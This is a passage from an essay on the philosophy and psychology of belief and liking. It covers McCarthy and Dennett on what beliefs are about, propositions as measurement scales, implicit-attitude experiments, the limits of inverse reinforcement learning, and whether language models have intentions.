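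A person's beliefs would fill far more than 28 letters, so it seems unlikely that Mara's thoughts about medicine could also be read as thoughts about football. But a codebreaker usually knows that the message is in English and what kind of code it uses. Quine's two linguists don't have that kind of knowledge, and their translations could both make good sense while differing in small, systematic ways. McCarthy allowed that there might be "a few fringe variants", and doubted that anyone could either find a substantially different interpretation or prove that none exists. This is enough for most psychology, though it doesn't refute Quine.

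### Tom at Shakey's Pizza Parlor

Dennett tested theories of what beliefs are about with a story about two branches of a restaurant chain. In McCarthy's retelling, Tom goes to a Shakey's Pizza Parlor in Riverside and carves his initials on the wall of the men's room. His friends drug him and take him to a Shakey's in Westwood, where he wakes up unaware that he has been moved. He believes that he carved his initials on the men's room wall. The puzzle is whether this is a true belief about the room in Riverside or a false one about the room in Westwood.

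In 1980 McCarthy wasn't sure whether AI researchers needed an answer. He thought the story might be a good example of non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can make you withdraw a conclusion. Tom uses one name, something like "the men's room", for the room he remembers and for the room down the hall. By default, he assumes a name used twice stands for the same thing both times. When he learns about the move, he replaces the one name with two.

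By 1988 McCarthy had turned this into a requirement that a robot's memory use a language in which learning a new fact takes as few changes as possible. Tom may have dozens of beliefs about the restaurant, such as where the door is and who was at the next table, but he adjusts immediately when someone tells him that he is in Westwood. He would have to correct every one of these beliefs if his memory had stored them as facts about "here", whereas if it had stored them relative to a context, he would only have to learn that he is now in a different one.

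In his 1989 draft review, McCarthy said that the idea of what a belief is about applies only within limits, and compared it to a D flip-flop, a computer part that stores one bit. The manufacturer specifies what the part will do if certain conditions hold, such as the input staying steady while the part reads it. If you break those conditions, the specification doesn't cover what will happen. Similarly, he thought our ordinary use of "about" assumes that nobody has secretly moved the believer, so asking which room Tom's belief is about breaks the "design rules" of the word. We may be able to extend the word to this case, but we would be making a new rule rather than discovering what the old one implied.

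McCarthy had already given a more general version of this argument in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He said that concepts like belief make sense only within approximate theories. A critic can always find a strange case where the theory gives no answer, but that doesn't make the concept meaningless in ordinary cases.

This answer works well for Tom's case, which hardly ever happens, but less well for Mara's, because medicines often have two names and patients often don't know it. Design rules that exclude everyone who has failed to recognise something would exclude a lot of everyday life. McCarthy would presumably design for Mara's case by using separate concepts, as above. For robots, he suggested that the manufacturer should guarantee that treating certain beliefs as about certain things won't make the robot fail in its goals, as long as people use it as specified. He left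 open what conditions would be enough for that.

### Propositions as a scale

We can also keep propositions but use them only to pick out mental states. When we say a bath is at 40°C, we use the number 40 to pick out one of the many temperatures the bath could have, but the number isn't part of the bath. On the measurement view, which Robert Matthews developed in 2007, we use propositions in the same way. When we say "Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash", we use a proposition to pick out one of the many states Mara could be in, but her mind needn't hold or grasp the proposition.

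One advantage is that it no longer matters much what propositions are. Moltmann (2013), in *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects*, points out that we could represent the proposition that John is happy as a list of John and happiness in either order, and nothing seems to make either order correct. This is a serious problem if one of the lists is supposed to be what people believe, but if the lists are only a scale, choosing between them matters no more than choosing between 40°C and 104°F.

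Moltmann also notes that "John hopes that he will win" makes sense, but "John hopes the proposition that he will win" doesn't. This is odd if hoping relates John to a proposition. The measurement view makes it less surprising, since we can also say that Mara weighs sixty kilos but not that she weighs the number sixty. (Moltmann's own solution is that reports like this involve things such as John's hope, which depend on a particular person and can still come true.)

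Some properties of a scale are not properties of what it measures. Twenty is twice ten, but a room at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C, as we can see by converting both to Fahrenheit (68 and 50). Similarly, a proposition has infinitely many logical consequences, but that doesn't mean Mara has infinitely many states in her head.

A scale can still be too coarse. Russellian propositions, for example, would give the same reading for trusting Zelin and trusting Ostrel. We can check a thermometer independently by putting two objects in contact. If no heat flows between them, they have the same temperature, whatever the thermometer reads. Psychologists have no agreed test like that for beliefs. On the measurement view, then, asking when two propositions are the same becomes asking which differences between people a belief report should capture.

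This view also makes the replacement proposal look less radical. Thurstone used numbers to place people on a line from unfavourable to favourable. A psychologist who reports beliefs uses propositions to place people in a much larger space, where believing that something causes a rash and believing that it prevents one are different positions. On this view, both methods measure people, and we can prefer the second for its extra detail without claiming that the first measures nothing.

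### Which problems cognitive science inherits

Dennett was right that there was no settled theory to borrow, but the lack of one matters more for some uses of "belief" than for others. The table compares the views on three of the problems.

| View | What are propositions? | Zelin and Ostrel | Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing is a relation to a proposition | Needs an answer | Needs an answer | Needs an answer |
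| Intentional stance, with notional worlds | Can ignore it | Must track how Mara sees things | Matters for truth and success, not for predicting what she tries to do |
| McCarthy's design approach | The designer chooses | Needs two concepts | Matters if the system leaves its usual environment |
| Measurement view | A choice of scale | Needs a fine enough scale | Depends on what the scale should measure |

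So psychologists can mostly leave the nature of propositions to philosophers. Twin Earth need not delay their work either, as long as they say whether they are describing what is inside a person or how that person is connected to the world. Physicists do something similar when they distinguish an object's mass from its weight, which changes if you take the object to the moon.

The problem about Zelin and Ostrel remains on every view of propositions, because it affects what people do. A theory that ignores it will make wrong predictions about patients.

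Developmental psychologists made a great deal of progress in studying beliefs while philosophers went on arguing about propositions. In a typical experiment, a child watches a puppet put chocolate in one cupboard and leave. Someone moves the chocolate to another cupboard, and the experimenter asks where the puppet will look. To answer correctly, the child has to realise that the puppet has a false belief. The experimenter has to distinguish believing that the chocolate is in one cupboard from believing that it is in the other, which is easy under any of the rival rules for content. Dennett himself helped to inspire this research.

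Some theories depend more than others on counting beliefs. The puppet experiment doesn't require a total, but Fishbein's sum does, and Mara's score depends on whether preventing a rash and keeping her skin free of rashes count as one outcome or two. A psychologist could follow McCarthy and adopt a rule just for this purpose, such as counting two outcomes separately only if Mara thinks she could get one without the other. The two outcomes would then count as one, which seems right, since she doesn't expect to benefit twice. But we couldn't use the same rule to decide whether Mara and her doctor share a belief about Zelin, so a survey of how many people hold that belief would need a different rule.

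## 1995 to 2026: Whether likes and dislikes can be replaced by beliefs and desires

Suppose a psychologist settles on a rule for counting beliefs and lists everything Mara believes and wants concerning Zelin. If liking Zelin is a further attitude that Mara has, the list is incomplete. But perhaps "Mara likes Zelin" is just a short way of reporting some of the beliefs and desires on the list.

Philosophers have argued about which of these views is right by asking what liking is. Psychologists also have relevant evidence. They can teach people that one thing prevents another, then check whether what people like follows from what they believe.

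### Liking a thing

In 2007 Michelle Montague argued against propositionalism, the view that every state of mind that is about something involves a proposition, or something very like one. She accepted this for belief but not for liking. She thought that vast numbers of likings are directed at a thing itself, such as chocolate, a smell or a picture in a museum, rather than at a proposition about it. She also thought that every desire depends on some liking. If so, the replacement proposal reverses the order of explanation, because it uses desires to explain liking when desires themselves depend on liking.

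Grzankowski (2016), in *Attitudes Towards Objects*, uses Fodor's idea of inner sentences to say more about what such a state could be. If John fears that a party will be poorly attended, he has an inner sentence with that meaning, but if he fears Sally, he needs only an inner name for her. Unlike a name, a sentence can be true or false, so we can test an attitude by asking what would make it accurate. John's fear about the party is accurate if the party is poorly attended, but if he loves Sally, it makes no sense to ask when his love is accurate. By this test, Mara's liking for Zelin is an objectual attitude, since nothing could make it accurate.

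Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, replies that attitudes to things explain too little. Jenny desires chocolate, a diamond necklace and a goldfish. We expect her to eat the chocolate, wear the necklace and keep the goldfish in a tank, but we can't infer this from a list of the objects she desires. We need descriptions such as "Jenny wants to eat chocolate", which specify what she wants to do with each object. Lists of objects also wrongly imply that Jenny and Charles want the same thing when both desire the actor Johnny Depp, even if Charles is a cannibal who wants to eat him.

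He makes the same argument about liking. Tim likes the taste of chocolate and Lou likes looking at its smooth brown surface, so we wouldn't say they share a liking. Mara and her pharmacist may both like Zelin, but she is pleased when it keeps her skin clear and he is pleased when it sells.

### Which clause to supply

Sinhababu suggests that to like something is, roughly, to get pleasure from sensing or imagining that it is so. To apply this to Mara, we have to say what is so. Imagining that she is swallowing a tablet may not please her, because Zelin makes her drowsy. Imagining that her skin is clear would please her whatever had cleared it, so that isn't a liking for Zelin in particular. Perhaps she likes it that Zelin is keeping her skin clear.

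That seems about right, but we could work it out only because we know so much about Mara. Sinhababu admits that he has no formula for turning "likes chocolate" or "desires Depp" into a clause, and that we need background information about the person to do it. A psychologist with a thousand questionnaires would have to collect that information too, so she would be doing more than translating the ratings.

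*Limits of Propositionalism* defends attitudes to things against Sinhababu. The paper concedes that desires are probably all propositional, and claims only that liking, loving, fearing and hating can be directed at things as well as propositions. Somebody can like Sally and also like it that Sally is in town. A philosopher who accepts both kinds of attitude can use any explanation that Sinhababu can, so Sinhababu would have to show that attitudes to things aren't needed to explain anything.

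Likes and dislikes do seem to explain some behavior. Someone may stay away from a party because he believes there will be only gin to drink and he hates gin. Jenny and Charles in a sense like the same thing, Depp, even if they like different things about him. Propositional descriptions leave out details too, since Charles might not be satisfied if his dinner came covered in wasabi.

Hating gin explains the man's absence only because we know that people drink gin at parties, since he might be happy to pour it down a sink. But the same hatred explains why he sends back a cocktail and gives away a bottle, and we would struggle to list in advance every desire it could give him. This is the best reason to keep "Mara likes Zelin", which lets us predict, if only vaguely, what she will do in situations that neither she nor we have thought about.

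### Snakes and smoke alarms

Defenders of objectual attitudes can point to fear, which is harder for propositionalists to explain. In one example, Adam and Barry have lived identical lives and never come across a snake, but Adam comes from a line of creatures that evolved to fear snakes and Barry doesn't. The two seem to have the same beliefs and desires, so Adam's fear must be something other than a belief or desire.

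Sinhababu answers that Adam would become more frightened as a snake got closer, but not if it coiled into the second letter of his name. So Adam fears being near snakes, which is more than fearing snakes. This shows that his fear depends on his relation to the snake, but it is less clear that he has a propositional attitude in any demanding sense, since a smoke alarm also responds to nearby smoke and ignores its shape.

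Sinhababu requires little for a desire to have a proposition as its content. In reply to the claim that dogs can't represent themselves or abstract relations, he says that whatever makes Rover try to eat the meat, instead of mating with it, helps to make his desire a desire that he eat it. If so little is required, a proposition can probably describe any liking that leads to one sort of behaviour rather than another. The replacement then succeeds, but it tells us less about what is in Mara's head than it seemed to. This position is close to the view that propositions are a scale for measuring people.

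We could instead keep the thing as the object and put the relation into the attitude. Jenny would then have an attitude of desiring-to-eat toward chocolate and a separate one of desiring-to-wear toward the necklace. Sinhababu objects that this produces an enormous number of kinds of attitude and doesn't explain what they have in common. The approach also goes wrong for belief. Mara's belief that Zelin prevents a rash could be an attitude of believing-to-prevent-a-rash toward Zelin, or an attitude of believing-that-Zelin-prevents-it toward the rash. These would be different attitudes, though they are clearly one belief. Russell avoided this problem by letting one belief relate several things at once.

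Some attitudes that look objectual can be convincingly analysed in terms of beliefs and desires. On Sinhababu's account, missing Athens is believing that you have left it and having an unsatisfied desire to be there. He is more tentative about love, suggesting that it may be a large collection of attitudes, such as wanting the other person to be happy for their own sake.

The problem with names remains whether or not likes and dislikes can be replaced by beliefs and desires. Grzankowski points out that Lex Luthor can fear Superman without fearing Clark Kent, though they are the same man, and that we need this distinction to predict which buildings Luthor will avoid. Grzankowski doesn't try to say when two inner names count as the same.

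### Measuring likes without asking

In psychology, the argument depended on a new kind of measurement. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji's 1995 article *Implicit Social Cognition* helped make the difference between deliberate and automatic evaluations a central topic. Three years later, Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test, which was designed to measure automatic evaluations.

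Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether Mara prefers Zelin to a rival drug, without asking her what she thinks of it. Mara sorts pictures and words as fast as she can, using two keys. At first, pictures of Zelin share a key with good words such as "joy", and pictures of the rival share the other key with bad words such as "pain". Later, the drugs swap keys, so Zelin goes with the bad words. If Mara is faster when Zelin goes with the good words, the psychologist takes this as a sign of an automatic preference for Zelin.

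Psychologists use "implicit attitudes" for the results of such indirect measures and "explicit attitudes" for what people say when asked. The indirect test measures only how quickly Mara presses keys, but these names can suggest that she has two attitudes to Zelin, one of them hidden.

One of the two most relevant theories of what produces those key presses comes from Gawronski and Bodenhausen's *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*. On this theory, people learn likes both by association, which links things in memory that occur together, and by working out what is true. If Mara keeps hearing a politician attacked with slurs she knows are false, she may come to associate him with bad things anyway. When asked what she thinks of him, she can set that reaction aside as poor evidence, but it may still slow her down in the sorting test.

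*Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning* (De Houwer, 2018) presents the other theory, which uses only propositions. On this view, seeing two things together changes how much we like one of them only because we form a belief about how they are related.

The word "prevents" leads the two theories, at least in their simplest forms, to different predictions. Every leaflet about Zelin mentions rashes, so the two constantly appear together. Mara's quick reactions should therefore be negative if they follow associations, but positive if they follow her belief that Zelin *prevents* rashes. The table gives the predictions for all four combinations.

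| What people learn about a drug | Reaction if it follows the association | Reaction if it follows the relation |
|---|---|---|
| It causes something good | Positive | Positive |
| It prevents something good | Positive | Negative |
| It causes something bad | Negative | Negative |
| It prevents something bad | Negative | Positive |

### The aliens and the scream

In 2013, Moran and Bar-Anan tested these predictions in *The Effect of Object-Valence Relations on Automatic Evaluation*, using cartoon aliens instead of drugs. Israeli students learned that one family of aliens started a relaxing melody, a second ended the melody, a third started a horrifying human scream, and a fourth ended the scream.

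Each sound lasted 10 to 30 seconds, and the students heard each one ten times. An alien that ended the scream appeared for the scream's last two seconds and stayed for the half second of silence that followed. So these aliens helped the listener by ending the scream, but they were on screen mostly while it was still playing.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 32 students and then with 59. The students rated how much they liked each family on a scale from 1 to 9, and the averages were as follows.

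| Family | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Started the melody | 7.63 | 7.54 |
| Ended the melody | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Started the scream | 2.25 | 2.76 |
| Ended the scream | 6.16 | 6.64 |

When asked, the students preferred the aliens that ended the scream to those that ended the melody. In the sorting test, they showed the opposite preference. A score above zero means a preference for the family that went with the melody. The score was 0.23 for the two families that started sounds and 0.21 for the two that ended them. In the second experiment, which used a different sorting task, the scores were 0.12 and 0.11. Whether an alien had started or stopped the scream apparently made no difference to how the students sorted.

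Around 95% of the students' answers about which alien did what were right, and the results held for the students who remembered all four roles. They presumably believed both that these aliens went with the scream and that these aliens stopped it. As Moran and Bar-Anan say, someone who thinks that only beliefs are involved has to explain why the first belief influenced the sorting more.

The pairing may have affected what the students said as well. Among the aliens that started sounds, the ratings in the first experiment differ by 5.38 points, but among those that ended sounds they differ by only 1.60. If the students had gone purely by who helped and who harmed them, we might expect the two gaps to be about equal. (They may also just have thought that starting a scream is worse than stopping a melody.)

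This experiment is neat but small, and its indirect measures were rather noisy. On a scale where 1 means that the parts of a test agree perfectly, consistency ranged from .62 to .82 in the first experiment and from .35 to .50 in the second. Noise could hide an effect of the relation, though it wouldn't easily produce a preference for the wrong aliens twice. The test also compared starters only with starters and enders only with enders, so we don't know whether the students' quick reactions favoured the aliens that ended the scream over the ones that started it. That comparison matters most for Mara. Moran and Bar-Anan warned that other comparisons might reveal an effect of the relation.

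### Medicines that prevent disease

In 2017 Hu, Gawronski and Balas published experiments much closer to Mara's case. People learned about products that prevented bad health conditions. In the first two experiments, they said they liked these products, but an indirect measure showed a negative reaction, as the associative account predicts. In the third, both kinds of measure mainly reflected the fact that the products prevented the conditions.

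That mixture is typical of the research as a whole. By 2023, there were 51 reports of experiments on this question, with 23,255 adult participants in total. Where the pairing and the relation pointed in opposite directions, the relation usually had the stronger effect, by an average of 0.97 standard deviations in what people said and 0.27 in the indirect measures.

Results on indirect measures vary widely around the average. Judging by the figures, the effect in a new experiment could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.46 to 1.00, where a negative number means that the pairing had the stronger influence. The result with the aliens is therefore unsurprising, though not typical. A patient's quick reactions to a medicine that prevents rashes will probably be favourable, but less reliably so than the patient's stated opinion.

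Other experiments suggest that even quick reactions can depend on details of how two things are related. In 2014, Zanon and colleagues told people that an unfamiliar word meant the opposite of the pleasant word that appeared with it. People then reacted negatively to the unfamiliar word on an indirect measure. *When People Co-occur with Good or Bad Events* compares statements such as "Bob causes positive outcomes" and "Bob predicts positive outcomes". The two statements had different effects on both explicit and implicit evaluations, though each connects Bob with good things.

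In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman tested whether implicit evaluations depend on what causes a reward or only on what appears with it. Their 1,082 participants watched a machine that gave out rewards. Some items switched the machine on, while others were merely present when the reward came out. As the title indicates, implicit evaluations were sensitive to what had caused the reward. If they had depended only on what appeared together, people should have preferred the items that were present with the reward.

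### Following the pairing or misremembering the relation

Comparing questionnaires with sorting tests has a drawback, because the two differ in many ways besides how automatic they are. Some researchers therefore use a single task in which people judge things as good or bad, and estimate mathematically what lay behind the answers. In one model of this kind, a person answers by the relation with probability R. If she doesn't, she answers by the pairing with probability C. If she does neither, she guesses "good" with probability B. For a drug that prevents something bad, the relation favours "good" and the pairing favours "bad", so

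P("good") = R + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

For a drug that causes something good, both favour "good", so we add (1 − R)C. Suppose R is 0.6, C is 0.2 and B is 0.5. People will then answer "good" 84% of the time for the drug that causes something good and 76% of the time for the drug that prevents something bad, a gap of 8 percentage points due to the pairing.

But C could measure the strength of an association, or it could reflect an incomplete belief, held by people who remember that Zelin had something to do with rashes, have forgotten what, and guess that it is probably bad. Bading (2021), in *Does association formation contribute to evaluative conditioning?*, argues that this sort of modelling cannot yet tell us whether two things merely occurring together affects evaluation, and that an ordinary result on the Implicit Association Test can't show that people have formed an association.

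Pairings do seem to have some effect of their own, though it is unclear what kind. *Does Co-Occurrence Information Influence Evaluations Beyond Relational Meaning?* reports four experiments in which people had more mixed feelings about something when its pairing with another thing and its relation to that thing implied opposite evaluations. Their computer-mouse movements also suggested mixed feelings in the three experiments where they experienced the pairings, but not in the one where they only received a description of them.

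Mara believes that Zelin works, and she is glad of it, but the packet reminds her of rashes. A person can be reminded of something without believing anything about it. If we record only what Mara believes and wants, we may miss why she keeps the packet at the back of the cabinet.

### Whether implicit attitudes are beliefs

Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, argues that quick reactions belong to a different kind of state. He thinks a belief must respond to the logical form of other thoughts, and offers two tests. A belief must respond differently to thoughts that differ in form, such as "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason", and in much the same way to thoughts that share a form, such as "I'm not kidding you" and "I kid you not".

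These tests don't require people to believe what the evidence supports. Suppose Madeleine hears a damaging rumour about a friend and refuses to accept it. She may be wrong, but she understands the rumour and rejects it because it conflicts with what she thinks of him. Her opinion of her friend is still a belief. It would be much stranger if she became more inclined to ask John about masonry every time someone told her that he was *not* a mason.

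Madva thinks that implicit attitudes behave in roughly this strange way. In a 2000 study by Kawakami and colleagues, people repeatedly pressed "NO" when they saw a face paired with a racial stereotype, and this seemed to reduce their bias. But they had also been pressing "YES" to pairings that went against the stereotype. Gawronski and colleagues separated the two tasks in 2008 and found that saying yes to the pairings that went against the stereotype reduced bias, while saying no to the stereotypes increased it. Madva thinks this is because implicit attitudes track only what people see, hear or think of together, and in what order, so the "no" has no effect.

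If this is right, "Bob is either a mailman or a murderer" should harm people's impression of Bob as much as "Bob is a mailman and a murderer". Madva treats this as a prediction to test. He is generally careful about the evidence, and notes, for example, that none of these studies had people simply say no to the pairings that went against the stereotype, which he thought was the crucial missing condition. But he also relies on the experiment with the aliens, and says the students automatically preferred both families paired with the melody to both paired with the scream. The test never compared the families in that way.

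Neil Levy takes a view between Madva's and De Houwer's. He holds that implicit attitudes respond to contents only "in a patchy and fragmented way" (quoted by Madva), which makes them too responsive to be mere associations but not responsive enough to be beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel also places them somewhere between believing and not believing.

The evidence since 2015 fits Levy better than Madva, who thought that implicit attitudes ignore logical form completely. The relation has a small effect on average, and the effect varies widely between experiments, which is about what we would expect if implicit attitudes are "patchy", as Levy says. Madva could reply that where the relation seems to matter, the cause is some difference in timing or attention. That explanation is hard to apply to the reward machine, where what people saw together favoured the items that hadn't caused anything.

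But "patchy" describes the results more than it explains them. We can't use it to predict whether Mara's quick reaction will reflect the word "prevents" on a given occasion. Madva's tests are useful even if his conclusion is wrong, because researchers can apply them to one relation at a time. They might find that people handle causes well and negation badly.

### Traits, and verdicts on the spot

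So far we have assumed that liking Zelin is a mental state. Edouard Machery argues instead that an attitude is a trait, like courage. A courageous person tends to do, feel and notice certain things when there is danger, and many different mental states contribute to that tendency. Similarly, to like Zelin is to tend to buy it, praise it, feel relieved on seeing it, and so on. Mara's beliefs and desires contribute to this tendency, but her habits, feelings and associations may too.

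On this view, a sorting test picks up one of the many things behind Mara's overall tendency to favour or disfavour Zelin, not a second, hidden attitude. If she says she likes Zelin but hesitates when it shares a key with "joy", she is somewhat less favourable to it overall than someone who says the same and doesn't hesitate.

Machery also doubts that the indirect measures are good enough to support the theories built on them. They correlate weakly with one another, the same person may get quite different scores on different days, and the scores are poor predictors of what an individual will do. The low consistency in Moran and Bar-Anan's second experiment is the kind of problem that worries him.

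The usual reply is that the tests could still measure something despite these problems. If quick reactions depend a lot on the situation, we should expect them to change from day to day. Explicit attitudes are also poor predictors of behaviour unless the question matches the action. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) combined 217 research reports with 36,071 participants and found significant correlations between the test and how people treat members of other groups. This answers the claim that there is no connection. But with so many participants, even a very weak correlation would be significant, so the result doesn't show that we could use the test to predict what Mara will do.

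Norbert Schwarz goes further than Machery in one respect, since he doubts that people have lasting evaluations at all. He thinks they construct an evaluation when they need it, from whatever comes to mind. If Mara has just seen a photograph of a rash, she will think of what Zelin spares her and rate it highly. After a drowsy afternoon at work, she may rate it lower. Her ratings will look stable if similar things come to mind each time.

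This view fits the replacement proposal fairly well. If Mara has no rating stored in memory, she makes one partly from her beliefs and desires, and Fishbein's sum roughly describes how. But she also draws on her mood and on how easily things come to mind. A bad mood can lower her opinion of Zelin without changing any of her beliefs about it.

A defender of stored attitudes can also apply the same argument to beliefs. If Mara constructs her liking on the spot, she may construct many of her beliefs that way too. Nobody had asked her before today whether Zelin is good value, and she may have had no view until she heard the question.

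### What replacement would keep and lose

If psychologists stopped talking about likes and talked only about beliefs and desires, they would keep most of what explains people's stated opinions. The students liked the aliens that stopped the scream because they believed those aliens had stopped it. Someone who recorded only which alien went with which sound would have predicted the opposite preference.

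Replacing likes and dislikes with beliefs and desires would mean losing a convenient summary. Patients who agree about nothing else can still be compared by how much they like Zelin, and an overall rating is a reasonable guide to many different things people might do. Asking for a rating is also much easier than calculating one as Fishbein did.

Psychologists who replace likes and dislikes with beliefs and desires might also miss some reactions that no belief explains, such as Mara's slight unease at the sight of the packet. The evidence for such reactions is mixed, and any that exist seem weak compared with the effect of what people believe. It is probably more common for people to keep liking something after they stop believing what made them like it. Calling that liking a desire explains nothing if the liking is the only evidence for the desire.

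Even the theories closest to full replacement don't go that far. Sinhababu tries to define likings in terms of propositions, but doesn't propose that we stop measuring them. De Houwer's theory is about how likes change, so it depends on likes existing. Both theories are compatible with treating "Mara likes Zelin" as true, useful, and mostly explained by her beliefs and desires.

Whether to describe people by their likes and dislikes or by their beliefs and desires depends on the purpose. A clinic deciding which of two drugs to stock can use its patients' ratings alone. If it wants Mara to take the tablet she already has at home, it needs to find out that she doesn't believe the tablet is Zelin.

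## 2000 to 2026: Attributing beliefs and goals to machines from their behaviour

The clinic can find out what Mara believes about the tablet by asking her. Suppose the clinic also has a chatbot that keeps advising patients with rashes to take Zelin. The chatbot may want their rashes to clear up, want them to leave satisfied, or want Zelin to sell. All three goals would lead to the same advice, so we can't tell from the advice alone which one it has.

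We also have to ask whose goal it is. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. The same model may be holding thousands of other conversations, and playing a pirate in some of them. The goal could belong to the model, to this one conversation, or to the helpful assistant that the model is playing. This question didn't come up for Mara because she has one body and one life.

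### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function they seem to be pursuing.

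The program has to assume how well people pursue their goals. It could assume that they do so perfectly, or that they are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to eᵛ, where v is the action's value to them. Noisily rational people usually choose good options but occasionally make random mistakes.

Many human mistakes aren't random, though. Mara walks past the Ostrel in her cabinet every time she goes out for Zelin. If the program assumes that she is noisily rational and knows what Ostrel is, it will infer that she likes the walk or dislikes Ostrel. Another year of observations would only strengthen that inference.

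Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is much more general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is then p(R). They ask whether an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation can work out R.

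The observer can't, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The table gives four explanations of why Mara takes Zelin.

| What Mara wants | How she acts on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her rash to go | She does whatever serves her wants best | She takes Zelin |
| Her rash to stay | She does whatever serves her wants worst | She takes Zelin |
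| Nothing at all | She follows fixed habits | She takes Zelin |
| To do each thing she in fact does, for its own sake | She does whatever serves her wants best | She takes Zelin |

The second explanation reverses both parts of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats any reward function the way p treats its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we give the reversed planner the reversed reward, the two minus signs cancel:

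(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The two Maras therefore do the same thing in every situation, and no further observation could tell them apart.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

A preference for the simplest explanation gives us little reason to reject the second one, even if it seems perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the second explanation needs only a couple more minus signs than the program for the first, so it is hardly longer.

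The third and fourth explanations may even be simpler than the first. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce what Mara does, and these two contain almost nothing else. A realistic account of her wants and mistakes needs much more. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details, along with information about which of them are mistakes.

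These results aren't equally secure. A program's length depends on its programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages. They also give only informal arguments that realistic explanations are more complex than the degenerate ones. But the minus signs are enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell whether Mara wants her rash to go or to stay.

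They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must already share some of them. Dennett's advice to treat a system as rational is also an assumption of this kind.

The same difficulty affects the theory that desires are dispositions to act. We attribute the double faults of Stampe's tennis player to nerves, which amounts to explaining them by his planner rather than his reward function. Asking him what he wanted would help in practice, but his answer is also behaviour, and a player whose reward function and planner were both reversed would give the same answer.

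Milder cases matter, even though nobody seriously thinks Mara is thoroughly reversed. Suppose she often skips her evening tablet, either because she forgets or because she would rather not feel drowsy the next morning. A machine that organises her day will remind her to take the tablet if its model of her says she is forgetful, but not if it says she is avoiding drowsiness. A record of how often she skips the tablet isn't enough to show which model is right.

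### When to talk about beliefs

The example of the evening tablet assumes that Mara has wants and beliefs of some kind, but we may doubt that machines have any. Jonathan Bennett, who had defended much of Dennett's approach, proposed that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and goals only if the explanation unifies a range of behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple switch accounts for everything we might explain by saying that it believes the room is cold. Mara meets the condition because she may respond to a rash by opening a packet, phoning her doctor or borrowing a tablet from her sister, and these movements have little in common except that each makes sense if she wants the rash to go and has certain beliefs.

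McCarthy was more permissive and thought we could ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, though this is more useful for machines whose workings we can't see. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use a test closer to Bennett's, which is whether explaining something by beliefs and desires is simpler than the alternatives and accurate enough across a wide range of possible circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts it more accurately. Explaining in terms of cells why someone buys coffee would be far more complicated than saying that she wants coffee, and any gain in accuracy would be too small to justify the added complexity.

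Predicting the next word accounts for everything a language model writes only in the sense that the firing of neurons accounts for everything Mara does, so having this one mechanism doesn't make language models fail Bennett's condition. Knowing that the clinic's chatbot predicts words doesn't tell us whether it will recommend Zelin to the next patient. If we suppose that it wants to help and believes Zelin prevents rashes, we can predict that it will, whatever words the patient uses and perhaps in whatever language.

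### Marion Starlight

Some people explain what language models write without attributing beliefs to them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues regard the models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have already said. In the same way, a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did, even if someone copied the page by accident.

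Lederman and Mahowald first defend this view against the objection that language models write sentences nobody has written before. A simple program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its files to produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, and its words and structure both come from human writing. Language models do something more complicated, but their sentences could still get their meaning from human writing.

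They then give an example that is harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state facts about them without saying who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have got its reference from earlier uses. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

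The new names might still depend on human intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources for these:

- Trainers who rate a model's answers may pass on their intentions. But models without this training plausibly use new names too.
- The model's makers may intend its words to have meanings. But another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could refer to Robespierre.
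- The person who typed the request may intend the new name to refer to someone. But a random process could have typed the same request.
- Readers may give the name its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising option, but it has to explain why the wind doesn't write meaningful sentences when it happens to blow sand into the shape of words.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, the general name for views like Dennett's, this would be evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't claim that interpretationism is true.

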